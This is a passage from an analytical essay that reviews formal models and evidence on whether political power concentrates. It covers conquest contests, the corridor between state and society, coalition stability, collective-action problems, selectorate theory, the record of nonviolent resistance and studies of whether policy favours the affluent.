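When m is above 1, waiting is dangerous because a neighbour who has conquered another kingdom is much harder to beat. The richest ruler gains from attacking everyone in turn, and gains even more by doing so before the others move. The other rulers can foresee that if they stay peaceful they will face a bigger enemy later, so even the poorest attacks at once. Dziubiński and colleagues prove that whenever at least three rulers remain, all of them choose war, and that the fighting ends with a single ruler in control of every connected kingdom. This holds even when there are few borders, as long as some chain of borders links all the kingdoms.

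Decisive war guarantees that power concentrates, but the eventual winner need not be the ruler who was richest at the start. If m is very high, any ruler with a path of conquest along which each next victim is weaker has at least an equal chance of ending up with everything, while a ruler surrounded by stronger neighbours has almost no chance. In the paper's examples, fighting tends to shift resources from the richest and poorest kingdoms to the middle ones before one ruler takes all.

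When fights are not very decisive (m below 1), the poorer side gains from fighting but would rather wait for its opponents to grow and then attack for a bigger prize. Peace can then last if no ruler is very rich, because each ruler knows that one attack would set off a war to the finish. If one ruler is rich enough, the others try to capture that kingdom, and again only one ruler is left. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2019, Dziubiński and colleagues let winners capture territory a piece at a time. A ruler who grows then becomes safer from total defeat, and one ruler ends up with everything whether m is above or below 1. Low decisiveness therefore protects less against concentration than the basic model suggests.

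Other features of war work against conquest. If fighting destroys part of the resources, a rich ruler attacks only when the gap in wealth is neither too small nor too large, since a very poor kingdom isn't worth the losses. Poor kingdoms can then survive as buffers between powerful ones. Rulers in the model also care only about average gains, but according to the paper, caution acts like an extra cost of war. A common way to represent caution is to value resources by their square root. A ruler who does this values keeping 20 units at 4.47 and an 80 percent chance of 30 at 4.38, and so doesn't attack, even though attacking would bring in 4 more units on average.

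### Rivals who spur each other on

Most rivals build up strength over years rather than stake everything on one war, and how much they build depends on whom they face. This is the idea behind *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), a book by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2022) sets out the mathematics.

In one model, an elite controls the state and builds up its capacity, such as tax offices and police. Society, meaning everyone else, builds up its ability to organise and act together. Both kinds of strength decay without continued investment, and building from a very low level takes extra investment. In each generation the two sides compete for the country's income, and the stronger side wins unless luck outweighs its advantage.

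Extra strength is useful only if it changes who wins, which is most likely when the sides are evenly matched. In a difference-form contest with λ = 4, a small increase in strength raises the chance of winning at a rate of 1.00 per unit when the sides are equal, 0.42 when they are half a unit apart, and 0.07 when they are a whole unit apart. Evenly matched rivals therefore push each other to invest, but when the gap is wide, the weaker side stops trying and the stronger side has little reason to grow further.

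The model has three stable outcomes. If the elite and society start roughly level, both grow to full strength, which Acemoglu and Robinson call an inclusive state. If the elite starts well ahead, society's strength falls to zero and the state becomes despotic. If society starts well ahead, the state withers. The corridor is the range of starting points that lead to the inclusive state. A despotic state ends up with less capacity than an inclusive one because it has no serious rival to keep up with.

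This seems to contradict Hirshleifer, whose weaker side fights harder instead of giving up. The difference lies largely in the formula that converts strength into a chance of winning. In the difference form, one more unit of strength raises both sides' chances equally, so the extra cost of building from a low level is enough to make the weaker side fall behind. In the ratio form, the weaker side gains more from each extra unit, four times as much when the strengths are 0.8 and 0.2. In a longer version of the paper, *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (2018), Acemoglu and Robinson point out that under a ratio-type formula, each side's incentive still peaks when its rival is equally strong. That is true if its own strength stays the same, but the weaker side still gains more from an extra unit than the stronger side does. Whether a gap discourages the weaker side thus depends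 partly on a formula that researchers mostly choose for convenience.

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the three outcomes with countries they regard as similar around 1600. The Swiss cantons had popular assemblies and sworn alliances that could hold off the Habsburg dukes. In Brandenburg-Prussia, the ruler Frederick William persuaded the representative estates in 1653 to grant him 530,000 thalers over six years and let his own officials collect the money. He later taxed without their consent. In Montenegro, the clans revolted when Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, and a clansman assassinated him in 1860. War threatened all three, but it led the Swiss to combine, helped Prussia's rulers dominate and left the Montenegrin clans much as they were. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that the effect of a shock depends on how strong the two sides already are.

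These cases are suggestive but weak evidence. Nobody measured the strength of state and society in 1600, so the claim that each country started where the model requires rests partly on knowing where it ended up. The paper also estimates that Swiss governments collected about 10 percent of national income in taxes in 1860, against 5 percent in Prussia, as the model predicts. But the recorded Swiss figure is 1.8 percent and covers only the central government. The paper raises it to 10 because cantons and towns collect several times as much as the federal government in modern data. Swiss oaths and assemblies were deliberate counterweights, so the Swiss case is not evidence that power stays balanced by default.

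### Many families, one prize

The corridor model has only two sides. Papazyan extends it to any number N of family lines, or lineages, and asks what happens as N grows. Each generation goes through the same steps:

1. A new member of each lineage inherits its power, less a fixed amount that decays.
2. Each member decides how much power to add. Costs are convex, meaning that adding twice as much costs more than twice as much.
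3. Society provides one prize, such as public money or a favourable law, and the difference form gives each lineage's chance of winning it.
4. The members collect their winnings, if any, and pass their power on.

Nobody looks beyond their own lifetime, and there is a limit to how much power a lineage can hold. The results are the same whether the lineages fight over the prize or divide it by bargaining under the threat of a fight.

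The value of a little more power is λ times a lineage's chance of winning times its chance of losing. This value peaks when the chance of winning is 50 percent and is small when a lineage is almost certain to win or lose. Suppose three lineages have chances of 60, 20 and 20 percent, and λ is 4. Extra power is worth 0.96 per unit to the leader and 0.64 to each of the others, so the leader invests more and pulls further ahead. This happens even if extra power is no easier for the powerful to gain, though the model allows for such an advantage.

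Papazyan proves that every stable outcome has one of four forms.

- In equality at full power, every lineage is at the ceiling. This lasts if the value of extra power exceeds the marginal cost of upkeep, which is the cost of the last bit of investment needed to offset decay.
- Nobody holds any power. This lasts if the value of extra power is no greater than the marginal cost of the first unit.
- In an oligarchy, some lineages are at the ceiling and the rest have nothing. Upkeep must be worthwhile for the oligarchs, and the first unit must not be worthwhile for anyone else.
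- In a dictatorship, one lineage holds power and the rest have none. The conditions are like those for oligarchy, except that a dictator with few subjects may stop short of the ceiling.

How power ends up divided in a society depends on how it was divided at the start. Lineages that start close together push one another to the maximum. If one starts far ahead, the rest give up. If two start level with each other and ahead of the rest, they compete with each other and leave the others behind.

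When all N lineages are equal, each has a 1/N chance of the prize, so extra power is worth λ(N − 1)/N². Papazyan's main example has λ = 4, a ceiling of 1 and a marginal upkeep cost of 0.3. The first unit of power costs 0.75 at the margin.

| Lineages | Value of extra power when all are equal | Does equality at full power last? | Does the state with no power last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | Yes | No |
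| 4 | 0.750 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | 0.306 | Yes | Yes |
| 13 | 0.284 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 0.040 | No | Yes |

With these numbers, keeping up full power is worthwhile only for a lineage with at least an 8.2 percent chance of winning. It is therefore worthwhile for each of twelve equal lineages, which have an 8.3 percent chance each, but not for thirteen, which have 7.7 percent each. In *Power Consolidation in Groups* (2025), an earlier set of slides, Papazyan explains that people have strong reasons to compete with a few close rivals and weak reasons to compete with many.

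Surprisingly, more decisive contests (those with a higher λ) make equality more robust. If λ rises from 4 to 8, equality at full power holds with up to 25 lineages instead of 12, because falling slightly behind does a lineage more harm. But this helps only societies that are already nearly equal. In unequal ones, Papazyan notes, the leader pulls ahead faster when λ is higher.

Dictators become more powerful the more subjects they have. In the difference form, even powerless people have a small chance of winning, and those chances add up. In the example, a dictator with one subject settles at 0.60 units of power, one with three subjects at 0.88, and one with five or more at the ceiling.

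### Does equality have to fail in large societies?

Papazyan proves that equality at full power always breaks down beyond some number of lineages, as long as the marginal cost of upkeep stays above zero. If power has no ceiling, dictatorships and small oligarchies remain stable in societies of any size, unless upkeep is too burdensome for anyone to keep power. Papazyan concludes that a few must hold power in large societies, and presents this as an explanation of Michels's iron law.

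The proofs support less than that, because the two propositions about large societies deal only with equality at full power. Lineages are also equal when none of them holds power, since each has the same chance of the prize. Papazyan calls this state "de-escalated egalitarian", gives the condition for its stability and includes it in a simulation of groups of up to ten. The value of extra power among equals falls toward zero as N grows, so this state is stable in every large enough group if the first unit of power has any positive marginal cost. In the example, it is stable from four lineages upward.

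This state is also fairly hard to leave. In a group of 100 lineages where the other 99 have nothing, a would-be dictator needs about 0.54 units of power, more than half the maximum, before that power is worth maintaining. A large enough stroke of luck could get someone there, and Papazyan notes that random shocks can push a society from one outcome to another, but small differences in power die out. The model implies that people in a large society can't all stay powerful and equal, though they may well be equal with no power.

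If the ceiling stays at 1, the example's dictatorship fails once there are more than 614 lineages, because the others' small chances add up, leaving the dictator with only about an 8 percent chance. Oligarchies fail at smaller numbers, so beyond 614 only the state without power is stable. Without a ceiling, small oligarchies survive, but Papazyan's formula for their maximum size appears to contain an error. It allows 26 oligarchs in the example, while the condition Papazyan derives it from allows 12.

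Without a ceiling, a dictator over a million lineages needs only about four units of power to win 92 percent of the prizes. Maintaining four units takes no more resources than maintaining one, because the model subtracts the same amount from every holder of power each year. Real armies and patronage networks usually cost more to maintain as they grow. Papazyan reports that decay in proportion to power gives similar results but makes the mathematics intractable. In this example, though, if power decayed by 10 percent a year instead, maintaining a dictatorship over more than roughly 670,000 lineages would take too many resources.

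Equality at full power fails in large groups mainly because the prize stays the same while the number of competitors grows. That assumption fits a presidency, since a country has only one whatever its population, but it fits public spending much less well. In an appendix, Papazyan lets the prize vary and shows that equality survives at any size if the prize grows fast enough. With the example's numbers, the prize must exceed about 0.075 per lineage in a large society. If it exceeds about 0.19, powerless lineages also find it worthwhile to start building power against a lone dictator. Papazyan treats such growth as a demanding condition, but also cites evidence that income per head doesn't systematically rise or fall with population. So if the prize is a share of national income, population size matters less than the size of each person's stake relative to the cost of power.

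The claim that power concentrates by default also depends, in both models, on people being fairly impatient. Acemoglu and Robinson prove that if both sides are patient enough, the inclusive state is the only stable outcome, whatever the starting point. Papazyan says the same holds in the larger model, where equality at full power becomes the only stable outcome. Patient lineages don't give up when they fall behind, because building up to the ceiling takes a limited time and the better chance of winning lasts indefinitely. Papazyan sets this case aside as uninformative. But firms, parties and ruling families often plan beyond one lifetime, so it is far from clear that short-sighted players are the better guide.

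It is also unclear how to count the lineages. Papazyan allows a player to be a person, a class, an ethnic group or an interest group. A country of 50 million people might therefore have 50 million players or three, which fall on opposite sides of the example's limit of 12. The number of players stays fixed because the model has no alliances, which Papazyan leaves to future work.

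## Can the weaker many combine against the stronger few?

Papazyan's lineages never form alliances, but every real ruler depends on other people. The French judge Étienne de La Boétie argued this around 1550 in the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, he wrote, and needs subjects to pay taxes, fill the army and inform on their neighbours. If they stopped, the tyrant would fall without a fight. The Scottish philosopher David Hume agreed in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). Since the governed are always stronger than their governors, Hume argued, rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". A Roman emperor could rule ordinary subjects by force, he wrote, but had to persuade the guards.

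La Boétie also saw why such rule lasts. Five or six people profit from being close to the tyrant, six hundred profit from serving the five or six, and six thousand from serving the six hundred. Anyone thinking of withdrawing their help has to consider what they would lose and what would happen to them if nobody else withdrew.

### Why subjects seldom withdraw their help

Suppose that getting rid of a bad ruler would be worth $1,000 to each of a million subjects, and that joining a revolt costs each participant $100 in risk and lost wages. If one more person raises the chance of success by one in 100,000, joining brings that person an expected benefit of one cent. Everyone therefore stays home, although removing the ruler would be worth a billion dollars to them together. The economist Mancur Olson made this free-rider problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who contribute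 nothing still enjoy the result, so each prefers to leave the work to others.

Small groups suffer less from free riding. If five barons stand to gain $1 million each, and each raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, joining is worth $100,000 to each. The others will also notice if one fails to turn up. Olson thought that large groups usually need separate rewards for members, such as the insurance that some trade unions offer. The few can therefore organise more easily than the many, which supports premise 4, that the weaker do not combine.

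The political scientist Barry Weingast described a different obstacle in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In a simplified version of the argument, a ruler governs two groups, A and B, with 8 units of wealth each. Resisting costs a group 1 unit and works only if both resist. If the ruler tries to take 3 units from each, a group ends up with 7 by resisting alongside the other, 5 by giving in and 4 by resisting alone. Each group will therefore resist if it expects the other to. The obstacle is that neither has a way to know that the other will act. Neither can free ride, because resistance fails unless both take part.

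A clever ruler takes 3 units from group A alone. Group B then has 8 if it does nothing and 7 if it helps A resist, so it does nothing, and next year the ruler can take from B. B will help only if it believes A's help later depends on it, and if both groups agree on what counts as an abuse. Weingast thought that constitutions and pacts between elites matter largely because they help groups reach that agreement.

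Some evidence suggests that rulers can exploit such divisions. According to *A Comment on Manekin & Mitts 2022* (Dollbaum, Dollbaum and Borbáth, 2023), Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts found that nonviolent campaigns succeed less often when excluded ethnic minorities run them. In their survey experiments, people saw a protest as more violent when a minority staged it than when the majority staged an identical one.

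Weingast's model treats each group as a single player, so it assumes the groups have already overcome Olson's problem. Individuals can face both Olson's problem and the problem of coordination. Many people would join a protest if it were big enough to be safe, but nobody knows how many others feel the same. Suppose 100 people are unhappy with a ruler. One will protest alone, another will join once one person is out, a third once two are out, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. All 100 end up protesting. If the second person instead waits for two others, the protest never grows beyond one person, even though the crowd's opinions are almost identical to those in the first case. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published this example in 1978.

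The economist Timur Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, told the economist Paul Krugman in an interview that once people could look out of the window at 300,000 others in the square, they all knew the regime was weak, and knew that everyone else knew it (Krugman (2025), in *Talking With Erica Chenoweth*).

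South Korea showed how fast the many can combine when they already have organisations and a clear limit on power to defend. One night in December 2024, the president declared martial law. According to Chenoweth, trade unions quickly called people to the parliament, and by morning they could credibly threaten a general strike, which convinced the generals that the attempt would fail. But 190 legislators had also voted that night to end martial law, and the constitution obliges a president to obey such a vote. Because the vote and the strike threat came within hours of each other, it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

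### When strength becomes a liability

Even when only a few people matter, the weaker ones have trouble combining because they may not be able to trust one another after they win. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008). In the model, each member of a ruling group has some strength and receives a proportional share of the spoils. Any coalition with more than half of the total strength can remove everyone else for good, and nobody can make a binding promise about what they will do next.

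Among three people with strengths 3, 4 and 5, any two can remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. So the weaker partner always refuses, and all three stay. If promises were binding, the two weaker people could remove the strongest and raise their shares of the total strength from 25 and 33 percent to 43 and 57 percent.

Now add a fourth person with strength 10. The other three have 12 between them, so they can remove the newcomer, and they are willing to because they know that they will be stable as a trio afterwards. The outcome depends on the exact strengths:

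| Strengths | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three stay |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 remove 10 |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 removes everyone else |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3 and 4 remove 5 |
| 3, 4, 8, 10 | 3, 8 and 10 remove 4 |
| 3, 7, 11, 20 | All four stay |

Someone with more than half of the total strength rules alone, but someone with slightly less than half may lose everything. In the last row, the three weaker members could together remove the member with strength 20, but the member with strength 11 would then remove the other two, so they leave the strongest in place. The strongest member is therefore in danger only when the others would be safe with one another afterward.

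### Allies who expect to fight each other

In this model the stronger side always wins, but *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) lets chance decide, using the ratio form of the contest success function. It also lets one person start a fight alone, after which the third person can join either side or wait. When decisiveness (m) is above 1, two survivors never stay at peace, because the stronger expects to gain by attacking. Anyone who joins an alliance therefore knows that if both allies survive, the stronger will attack the weaker.

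People may join forces anyway. If three equally strong people each have a third of the spoils and m is 2, two of them together beat the other 80 percent of the time, and then each has an even chance against their former ally. Each ally therefore has a 40 percent chance of getting everything, which is better than a guaranteed third if they don't mind risk.

The trio of 3, 4 and 5 is no longer safe either. When m is 2, the strongest can attack the middle one while the weakest waits. The strongest then takes everything 45 percent of the time, compared with its peaceful share of 42 percent. When m is 4, the middle one can attack the strongest. The weakest then has a 19 percent chance of ending up with everything if it joins the middle one and a 15 percent chance if it waits. Both are worse than its peaceful share of 25 percent, but it can no longer choose peace, so it joins the attack, and the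 middle one ends up with everything 60 percent of the time. The stability that Acemoglu and colleagues found thus depends partly on their assumption that nobody can start a war without enough allies to win it.

Polborn and Polborn illustrate this with the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Kamenev and Zinoviev, while Trotsky stayed out. By 1930 Stalin had pushed all six from power. The example fits the model closely, but the model also allows many other sequences, so one good fit is weak support.

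Polborn and Polborn conclude that stable trios are rare, and such trios may be even rarer than the paper suggests. The paper lists a trio with shares of 10, 40 and 50 percent as stable when m is 2.2. But under the model's own rules, the strongest can attack the middle one while the weakest waits, and win everything 60 percent of the time.

The paper also accounts for the destruction caused by war, which is greatest when the sides are evenly matched. In the same trio, the strongest then does better by removing the weakest, because that war destroys little. The two survivors stay at peace because a war between them would destroy too much. On average they end up with about 52 and 44 percent of the original spoils, instead of 50 and 40, so both have a reason to remove the third.

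This changes the role of premise 5, that the winners stay few and united. When the winners in Polborn and Polborn's basic model fight each other, power concentrates further, because each fight leaves fewer people. Fights among the winners spread power only if the rivals recruit outsiders. Neither model includes outsiders, so neither can show how often rivals recruit them.

### How small can the ruling circle get?

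*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists, centres on the size of the ruler's circle. Their selectorate theory distinguishes the selectorate, everyone with some formal say in choosing the ruler, from the winning coalition, the supporters the ruler can't do without. In a dictatorship with sham elections, millions may belong to the selectorate but only a few dozen to the winning coalition.

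A ruler can keep a small coalition loyal cheaply, particularly when many people could replace its members. Suppose the ruler has 100 units of money to spend each year. A rival offers the ruler's supporters the whole 100 for one year, but will then choose permanent supporters at random from the selectorate. The supporters value next year's money at 90 percent of this year's.

| Winning coalition as a share of the selectorate | Ruler must pay supporters | Ruler keeps |
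|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 90 |
| 50% | 18 | 82 |
| 90% | 53 | 47 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

If a ruler's coalition is 1 percent of the people it could be drawn from, a supporter who defects has a 99 percent chance of getting nothing after the first year, so small payments are enough to keep supporters loyal. The number of supporters also affects what the ruler spends money on. A hundred units of money would make ten generals rich but would be worth almost nothing divided among ten million voters, so a ruler who needs that many voters does better to pay for roads and clean water.

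A ruler can't do without some people's help, so the circle doesn't shrink to one person. Somebody has to command the troops, collect the taxes and guard the ruler. If a ruler stops paying people who can still bring down the government, a rival can recruit them. Supporters may also refuse to help with a purge when they expect to be next, as the weaker members do in the trio of 3, 4 and 5. Rulers can make their supporters less dangerous, though. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys work that explains why dictators appoint loyal people to jobs that require competence.

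Selectorate theory takes the size of the coalition as given. Desierto and Koyama (2023), in *Feudal Political Economy*, object that it leaves out how the coalition forms and who belongs to it. The evidence for the theory is also disputed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues measured coalition size with indicators that overlap heavily with standard measures of democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of the statistical support disappears once researchers control for democracy properly.

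Desierto and Koyama model a medieval king who offers each lord a share of the realm's resources in return for the lord's soldiers and land. Lords who rebel take back what they can. In the published version (2024), the king shares more with lords who could take more away, because their rebellion would cost the king more. Castles therefore helped hold feudal kingdoms together, since a lord with a castle was worth bargaining with. Once kings no longer relied on nobles' soldiers, they could crush a rebellion instead of buying it off, and castles became an obstacle to them. The bargains were fragile even in England, where kings were comparatively strong. Desierto and Koyama estimate that significant armed conflict broke out within England in about one year in seven between 1066 and 1500.

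### The record of mass resistance

Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and reported that the nonviolent ones were more than twice as effective. They attribute the difference to participation. More people are able and willing to join a strike or a march than an armed group, and a large, varied crowd is more likely to win over soldiers, officials and business owners. In South Africa, for example, many white business owners began to support the movement against apartheid after strikes and boycotts by Black South Africans.

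Chenoweth later counted 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a government or win independence for a territory (*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, 2020). Among those that had ended, about 51 percent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded, meaning they reached their goal within a year of their peak.

But success has become rarer. As many as 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but less than 34 percent have since 2010. Violent campaigns since 2010 have done even worse, at 8 percent. In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed the movements themselves. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010, and organisers relied more on demonstrations than on strikes, which hurt a regime more. Chenoweth also noted that governments had learned to infiltrate movements and provoke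 them into violence, and in the 2025 interview asked how far this learning explains the decline. The fall in participation is consistent with that explanation, because infiltrating movements and imprisoning organisers also makes crowds smaller.

Critics have concentrated on the comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's eight main regressions, which try to isolate the effect of nonviolence from other influences such as regime type. In three of them, the effect was not statistically significant. The book had marked it as highly significant because it had tested nonviolence jointly with the number of participants. Dworschak also suspected that researchers had missed failed nonviolent campaigns, which attract less attention than failed wars. Another scholar had found 13 missing campaigns in South America,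 including 11 nonviolent ones, of which only three had succeeded. In Dworschak's simulations, adding one failed nonviolent campaign usually made the effect insignificant in the fullest of the regressions where it had been significant.

The regressions are fragile partly because they hold the number of participants constant, even though attracting participants is how nonviolence is supposed to work. When Dworschak left that variable out, the effect grew and depended less on missing campaigns, but other unmeasured differences could still explain it. Missing campaigns are less likely to explain the raw gap in success rates. To bring the nonviolent rate down from 51 percent to the violent rate of 26 percent, researchers would have to have missed almost as many failed nonviolent campaigns as the nonviolent campaigns they recorded in total. But the raw gap can't show that nonviolence causes success,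 since people may choose peaceful methods where the regime is already weak.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026) went further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* They found misreported results and estimates that changed under modest adjustments. They concluded that the data provide no clear basis for a substantial advantage for nonviolence, though they don't claim that it backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* also lists their August 2026 working paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*.

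Organised masses have often brought down governments, which matters more here than whether peaceful methods beat violent ones. But the data include only campaigns that formed, so they leave out places where people were unhappy but did not organise. Removing a ruler also doesn't always disperse power. Mass protests in Sudan helped bring down Omar al-Bashir in 2019. Two years later the heads of the army and of a rival paramilitary force seized power together, and in 2023 they went to war with each other.

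Successful campaigns involve a small part of the population. Chenoweth noticed that no campaign in the original data failed if at least 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak. The Harvard Kennedy School quotes Chenoweth as later calling this figure a rule of thumb and saying that organisation, momentum and leadership are probably just as important. In Bahrain, about 7 percent of the population mobilised between 2011 and 2014, but the monarchy survived. Saudi Arabia had sent troops, which Chenoweth interprets as a way to avoid defections among Bahrain's own forces.

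Premise 4 therefore depends heavily on how many people a ruler needs. Bahrain's rulers could survive without their subjects' cooperation because they had foreign soldiers, and machines might one day serve the same purpose. A Norman king had no substitute for the barons' knights, so he had to share land with the barons. Even when rulers need many people, those people can fail to combine if they can't see how many others would join them, or if they expect their allies to turn on them after the victory.

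## Does wealth buy political power, and does political power bring wealth?

Rulers pay soldiers and supporters with money they often get by holding office. In a democracy, a rich donor can help elect a politician who then cuts the donor's taxes. Stiglitz describes a vicious loop in which economic and political inequality increase each other, which requires both that wealth buys political power and that political power brings wealth. Even then, inequality may not keep growing, because that depends on how strong the two effects are.

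### How strong the links have to be

Suppose that 10 percent more wealth brings 5 percent more political influence, and 10 percent more influence brings 8 percent more wealth. A family has a lasting advantage, such as better land, that makes it 10 percent richer than its neighbours. This gives it 5 percent more influence, which brings another 4 percent of wealth. That extra wealth brings 2 percent more influence and then 1.6 percent more wealth, and the next round adds 0.64 percent. Because the gains keep shrinking, the family's lead in wealth settles near 17 percent.

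Each round adds 0.4 times as much as the one before, because 0.5 times 0.8 is 0.4. If that product were 1, each round would add as much as the last.

| The two ratios multiplied | Where a 10% lead in wealth ends up |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.4 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 159% |
| 1 or more | Grows without limit |

Evidence that money buys influence and that influence makes money shows only that the two reinforce each other. Whether this widens gaps a little, a lot or without end depends on how much influence a given amount of money buys and how much money that influence brings in.

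### Whose preferences does policy follow?

*Testing Theories of American Politics*, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), is the best-known study of whether wealth brings political influence. It uses 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific change in US federal policy. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, whom they used to represent the economic elite. They also counted how many powerful interest groups were for and against the change, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

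The preferences of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predict policy when considered alone. Gilens and Page then put all three into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. The coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other two groups neutral, a change that 20 percent of the affluent favoured had an 18 percent chance of adoption, and one that 80 percent favoured had a 45 percent chance. The chance stayed near 30 percent whatever share of average citizens favoured the change.

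Business groups together had almost twice the effect of mass-membership groups such as trade unions, but only because more of them took part. A single business group had about as much influence as a single mass-membership group. The larger number of business groups fits Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large ones.

Because the regression is not an experiment, it cannot distinguish the influence of the affluent from views that politicians already share with them, for example because they went to the same universities. The three measures together also explain only about 7 percent of the variation in which policies the government adopted.

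Critics started from the fact that the rich and the middle mostly want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of both groups agreed in 1,594 of the 1,779 cases. In the other 185, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Bashir (2015) reported the same 47 percent in a review of the same data. The rich did not always want conservative policies. For example, they won access to the abortion pill RU-486 over the objections of the middle.

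The nearly even score understates the advantage of the rich. The government adopted only 60 of the 185 disputed changes, so whoever opposed a change usually won, and the middle opposed changes more often than the rich did. If neither group had had any influence, the middle would have won about 98 of the 185 cases, but it won 87. Adoption rates are a better comparison. The government adopted 37 percent of the changes that only the rich favoured and 26 percent of those that only the middle favoured, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The rich do have an advantage, but it is much smaller than the gap between 0.76 and 0.03.

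*The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (Gilens 2015), a reply to an earlier critic, distinguishes influence from agreement. Average citizens often get what they want because the affluent want it too, but this gives them no protection when the two groups disagree. The distinction matters for the argument about concentration because Weber's definition of power concerns getting one's way against resistance. It also makes influence hard to measure, since only cases where the groups disagree are informative, and there are few of them.

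Bashir also argued that the regression could produce a near-zero coefficient for average citizens by accident. In simulated data where their true coefficient was about 0.4, the method put it near zero more than 20 percent of the time. But the simulation kept only about 5 percent of the datasets it generated, and those had unusually low coefficients for average citizens. Converting the outcome to a yes or no also shrank the true coefficients. Without these two steps, the share of near-zero results falls below 1 percent, so this objection fails.

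A stronger criticism came in May 2026. Gilens had also tried to separate the income groups by looking only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) showed that this step creates a statistical illusion called Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of two groups disappears or reverses when they are combined.

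Imagine two groups of policies. Among those the affluent like more than the poor do, 40 percent pass when 30 percent of poor people support them, and 46 percent pass when half do. Among those the poor like more, 25 percent pass when half of poor people support them, and 31 percent pass when 70 percent do. Within each group, policies with more support among the poor pass more often. But when the groups are combined, the pass rate falls from 40 to 31 percent as support among the poor rises from 30 to 70 percent.

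Enns simulated a country in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence and applied Gilens's method to it. The method gave the poor a coefficient of −0.01 and the affluent 0.49, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens found in the real data. When Enns corrected for the paradox, the real coefficients became 0.33 and 0.31. These similar coefficients are not evidence of equality, because the corrected method still showed the poor as having influence in a second simulation, where policy followed only the affluent. This happened because the two groups' opinions are so alike. Enns concludes that one can't tell from these data whose preferences policy follows. The same goes for the regression by Gilens and Page, whose result is sensitive to an uncertain correction for errors in the surveys.

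Even after the correction, policies that the affluent liked more than the poor did had about three times the odds of adoption. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, asked Enns whether this wasn't close to what people had taken from the original research. Enns doubts that this is an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, only 17 percent of them wanted to cut Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, by $700 million, but even fewer of the poor did, so this cut falls among the policies with better odds. Enns is right that nobody benefits when a policy they dislike passes. But whatever the mechanism, the system is still tilted if proposals do better when the affluent like them more than others do.

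None of these studies measures the influence of the very rich. The 90th percentile in Gilens and Page was a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, and Enns points out that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn that much together. Gilens and Page think their estimates are too low because the truly wealthy have still more influence. That seems likely, but it is a guess, because the surveys reach very few of them.

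### The same question in other countries

*The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) examines about 3,000 policy proposals in thirty European countries over almost forty years. Governments were somewhat more likely to do what the richest fifth wanted than what the poorest fifth wanted, with the middle in between. If wealth buys influence, this gap should be largest where the rich are furthest ahead, but it was not systematically larger in countries with more income inequality, looser rules on campaign money, weaker unions or lower turnout.

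This is among the better evidence against a strong loop, because it compares many countries with different levels of inequality. But the evidence is correlational, and income inequality may be a poor guide to the wealth of the few people who can finance a party. The review *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* found that published estimates of the gap are smaller for the United States than for other developed democracies, although one would expect the opposite given American levels of inequality and campaign spending.

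Who is in government seems to matter more than wealth. López-Yagüe's *The Median, the Partisan, and the Rich* studied 20 European countries from 1985 to 2018 and found that on economic policy, left-wing governments followed the preferences of lower-income groups and right-wing governments those of higher-income groups. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer's *The Party or the Purse?* (2019) examined 49 US Senate votes between 2001 and 2015. It concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent, and that senators who had to choose between their party and affluent constituents generally sided with their party. The rich therefore gain and lose influence as governments change, which could not continue for long if wealth and political power reinforced each other without limit.

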